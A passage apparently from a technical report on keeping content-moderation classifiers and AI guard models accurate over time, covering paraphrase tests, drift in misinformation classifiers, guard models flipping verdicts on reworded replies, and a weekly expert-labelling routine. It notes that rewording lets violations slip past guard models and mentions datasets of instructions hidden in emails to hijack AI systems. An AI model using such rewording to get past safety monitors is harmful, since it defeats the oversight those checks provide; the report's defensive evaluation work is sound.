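The estimate that needs fewer expert labels covers only violations that the second model can find. Reworded violations that both models miss never reach the experts, and a small random sample of the remaining messages won't reveal them. If experts label 1,000 of the other 990,000 messages and find no violations, there could still be about 3,000 among them, three times the total number of violations in the example.

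To look for such rewordings, the team can take 250 known violations, have a language model reword each one, and run the classifier on both versions. Experts only have to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed, because the original label then still applies. This method covers only the kinds of rewording that somebody has thought of.

### How far performance falls on later or unfamiliar content

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) ran the most detailed test for misinformation. They collected 4.2 million articles by 488 news publishers from 2017 to 2022 and trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, to separate reliable articles from unreliable ones. They then tested it on kinds of article left out of its training, and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

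| What the model had not seen | Score on familiar articles | Score on unfamiliar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| The COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The pandemic did not lower the models' scores, although it brought many new words. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest this is because established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about earlier events. Time may also lower scores less than it appears to from the first row, because that row includes tests on earlier years. In a separate breakdown by year, models trained on articles from 2018, 2019 or 2020 scored only 0.02 to 0.05 lower on articles from 2022 than on their own year, a far smaller drop than the change of political side caused.

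The model behind these results is now outdated, and the labels describe publishers, not articles. When the researchers read 157 articles, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. The model may therefore have learned to recognize how unreliable publishers write, which would explain why it had more difficulty with unfamiliar publishers than with an unfamiliar disease. Two newer reasoning models, from Google and DeepSeek, scored 0.46 and 0.52 on a smaller sample where the trained model scored 0.41. Their written reasoning often included prior information about the publishers quoted, so the articles were not really unfamiliar to them.

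Classifiers for other categories can become outdated faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange. Without retraining, its AUROC fell in a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Engagement probably changes with fashion more than safety violations do. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech and found that results on fixed benchmarks did not match results on tests that allow for changes in language.

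Xin and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to catch about 85% of toxic comments in its original data, but its recall fell to 71% on the hateful posts in DynaHate. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since "toxic" and "hateful" are defined differently. Retraining on 800 selected posts brought recall back to 85%, but the researchers also reset the threshold to target 85%. Macro F1 hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.4%, so the retrained classifier may have improved recall mostly by flagging more posts overall.

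### How rewording changes a guard model's verdicts

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on chatbot replies and paraphrases of them. The models were two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, all now superseded or ageing. The paper measured how often at least one paraphrase got the opposite label from the original reply.

| Guard model's verdict on the original reply | Replies with at least one changed label |
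|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Uncertain | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

A guard model's confidence was a good sign that its verdict would stay the same when a reply was reworded for safe replies, but not for unsafe ones. This is a problem for accuracy estimates based on confidence, because a guard model may confidently block a reply in one wording and let it through in another.

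The figures for unsafe replies are rough, though. Values of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, for example, suggest that some models had only a handful of replies in that group. A reply also counts as changed if a single paraphrase gets a different label, so the rate rises with the number of paraphrases. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning. The paper's main example pairs "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" with "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", and the second arguably implies something about the user that the first does not.

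Pinneri and Louizos reworded chatbots' replies rather than users' requests. The closest recent evidence on requests comes from Faulkner and colleagues, whose datasets include many disguised ones. The three guard models in their study missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged, averaged over the datasets. Some of those misses probably occurred because no rule covered the item. Several datasets consist of instructions hidden in emails or documents to hijack an AI system, and a policy on harmful content may not cover such instructions. None of these tests has a separate result for professional advice.

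### A monitoring routine

A team can run the unlabelled tests every week and save its experts' time for the cases in the table.

| Signal | What experts should label |
|---|---|
| The policy changes, or a guideline or fact-check behind a label does | Every gold item that depends on it, immediately |
| An embedding test shows an unusually large change in content | About 100 of the messages that look newest |
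| The flag rate or confidence moves, but the score on the frozen gold set does not | About 100 flagged messages, and the least confident of those that passed |
| A second model flags more messages that the classifier passes | A random sample of those messages |
| The classifier misses more known violations after rewording | The rewordings it missed, to confirm that they still break the policy |
| Three months pass without any signal | About 250 violations found by targeted sampling, and 190 old gold items |

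Five independent weekly tests at the 5% level would produce about 13 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, and content always changes a little. Setting each test's threshold from the normal variation in past weeks is better than reacting to every statistically significant result. If the first 100 labels show more errors than usual, the team can pay for the larger check of recall.

The last row is there because a change in how experts read the policy gives no signal. They should relabel the 190 old items without seeing their earlier answers. If they normally contradict themselves on 3% of items, relabeling 190 gives the team about an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 10%. For misinformation, they also need to look up the current evidence, or they may repeat an outdated verdict.
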